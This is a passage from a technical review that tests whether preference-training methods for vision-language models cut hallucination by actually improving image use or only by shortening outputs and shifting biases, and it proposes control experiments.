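Early stopping alone reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of photos, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO did no better than the shortened captions. RLAIF-V had the clearest advantage over them, and in a separate test it was the only method whose preference for real objects depended strongly on the image.

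Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of this. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's, yet they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. With captions of equal length, early stopping explained at most 22% of the improvement for the first three models. Making those models write longer captions recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost coverage, and about 95% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

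Yes/no tests have an equivalent problem. Lee shifted the untrained model's threshold between "yes" and "no" until it said "yes" as often as each trained model. Its accuracy on POPE was then within 0.8 points of the trained model's. The changes in POPE scores therefore came almost entirely from how readily the models said "yes". Control experiments on contrastive decoding gave the same result.

Lee tested one method that uses damaged images, POVID. It lost no coverage, but its share of invented mentions fell by only 0.7 points, which left little improvement to explain. Training with mDPO reduced the share of Bunny's descriptions with a hallucination from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage also fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, a loss that Wang and colleagues call minor. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage did not fall. Lee's comparison would show how much of Bunny's drop in hallucinations could have been achieved by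 stopping early.

Smaller losses of coverage are common. When *Beyond Seeing* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 with several variants of DPO, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.9% to 25.1–26.9%, and coverage fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) found that decoding methods also tend to reduce coverage or detail along with hallucination.

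A more extreme case comes from the speech recogniser Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested a version that other developers had fine-tuned on data that included many such recordings, with no text as the correct output. The fine-tuned version produced text for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the original. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. The fine-tuning also covered other material, so the non-speech examples may not explain the whole loss. Still, this result would be expected if the model had learned to write less in general. The same could happen to a vision-language model if all its rejected answers describe things and the chosen ones decline to.

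### Exchanging one bias for another

Training can also change which source a model favours without making it better at choosing between sources. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question and two passages, one as text and one as a picture of a page. The passages supported different answers, and both contradicted the model's prior knowledge. The untrained model mostly followed whichever passage came last.

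The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs in which the true answer was chosen and the answer supported by a misleading picture was rejected. They also tried a steering vector that pushes the model towards text, and ordinary fine-tuning on conflicting material. The percentages below restate their measure of imbalance as the share of answers that followed the picture, among those that followed either the picture or the text, so 50% would be balanced.

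| Method | Picture first: before | Picture first: after | Text first: before | Text first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.6 | 6.0 | 84.2 | 82.8 |
| Steering, highest strength | 30.7 | 6.5 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.5 | 16.5 | 86.9 | 76.0 |

DPO slightly improved balance when the text came first. When the picture came first, the model already favoured the text, and DPO made that preference much stronger, which a test using only the text-first order would have missed. This would be expected if the model had learned to discount pictures in general, since every training pair rejected the answer based on the picture. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to balance in both orders, but it used additional data, so the preference loss may not be why DPO did worse.

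These pairs contain misleading pictures instead of degraded ones, but pairs built from blind answers can be just as one-sided. Changing the strength of the damage does not correct this. Park, Lee and colleagues tested the distinction in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). They drew handwritten digits with textures and trained simple classifiers on fixed image features to name the digit. In some training sets the texture always matched the digit, and in others it matched only as often as chance. At test, the digit and the texture pointed to different answers. They repeated the experiment with textures laid over CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects.

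| Training images | Digits named correctly at test (%) | Objects named correctly at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texture matches by chance | 58.9 | 56.9 |
| Texture always matches | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Texture always matches, image degraded | 3.8 | 5.6 |

Degrading the images barely helped with the digits and made the results worse with the photos. Texture still predicted every label, and the degraded images contained less other information for the classifier to use. Only breaking the link between texture and label made the classifier rely on the object.

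In the banana example, the corresponding cue is whether an answer is the expected one. Adding noise to the photos may change which errors the degraded run makes, but as long as "yellow" is always the rejected colour, the cue still perfectly predicts which answer is rejected. The developer has to add pairs in which "yellow" is the preferred answer. Park and colleagues also found that this protection doesn't last. When they trained whole networks on photos with uninformative textures, accuracy on conflicting photos was 30.5%. One pass through data with highly predictive textures cut it to 4.7%, and it eventually fell to zero. The developer would probably need to keep a balanced set of pairs in the data throughout training.

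Researchers have previously mistaken a weaker prior for better use of the image. Around 2019, two methods trained question-answering models to depend on the parts of an image that people had marked as relevant. Both improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a test whose answers are distributed differently from those in the training set. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong parts of the image.

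| Image regions used in training | First method (HINT) | Second method (SCR) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The same model without this extra training on image regions scored 40.1%, so irrelevant regions produced the whole gain. The researchers then removed the regions and added a penalty that pushed down every answer, right or wrong. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training set, the model reached 48.9%. All these treatments made the model favor common training answers less, which helps when the test has different common answers. On a test with the same common answers as training, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method.

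Models trained on the relevant regions more often gave correct answers that depended on a relevant part of the image, but these made up only 30% of correct answers for one method and 20% for the other. The accuracy scores had not shown this, and a single benchmark score would not show it for a model trained on blind answers either.

### Controls

The controls below start from the same model and test it with intact images. Each changes one thing about the standard pipeline.

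1. **Randomly paired negatives.** Replace each blind answer with a blind answer to a different question of the same type. This keeps the style of blind answers but breaks their connection to the question. It counts against the method if most of the gain survives, because the model must then have learned from the style or from a general push against its usual answers.

2. **Length-matched pairs.** Keep pairs of nearly equal length, and make the chosen answer the longer one in half of the rest. If the gain largely disappears compared with an equal number of unmatched pairs, length was driving it. For captions, the untrained model should also be stopped at the same coverage of real objects. A method that hallucinates no less than those shortened captions has only taught the model to say less.

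3. **Correctness-filtered pairs.** Keep pairs with a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, and compare them with an equal number of unfiltered pairs. A clear advantage for the filtered pairs counts against the claim that the method needs no answer key. If the filtered pairs produce no gain at all, the original gain did not come from correcting errors.

4. **Training without images.** Remove the images during training, or replace them with gray canvases, and leave the answers unchanged. If this recovers most of the gain, as it did in some reinforcement learning experiments, training taught the model little about using images.

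5. **Counterfactual pairs at test.** Ask the same question about two images with different correct answers, and give credit only if the model gets both right. The expected answer should be correct for one of the images. If ordinary accuracy rises but accuracy on these pairs does not, the model has changed its bias and still does not use the image any better.
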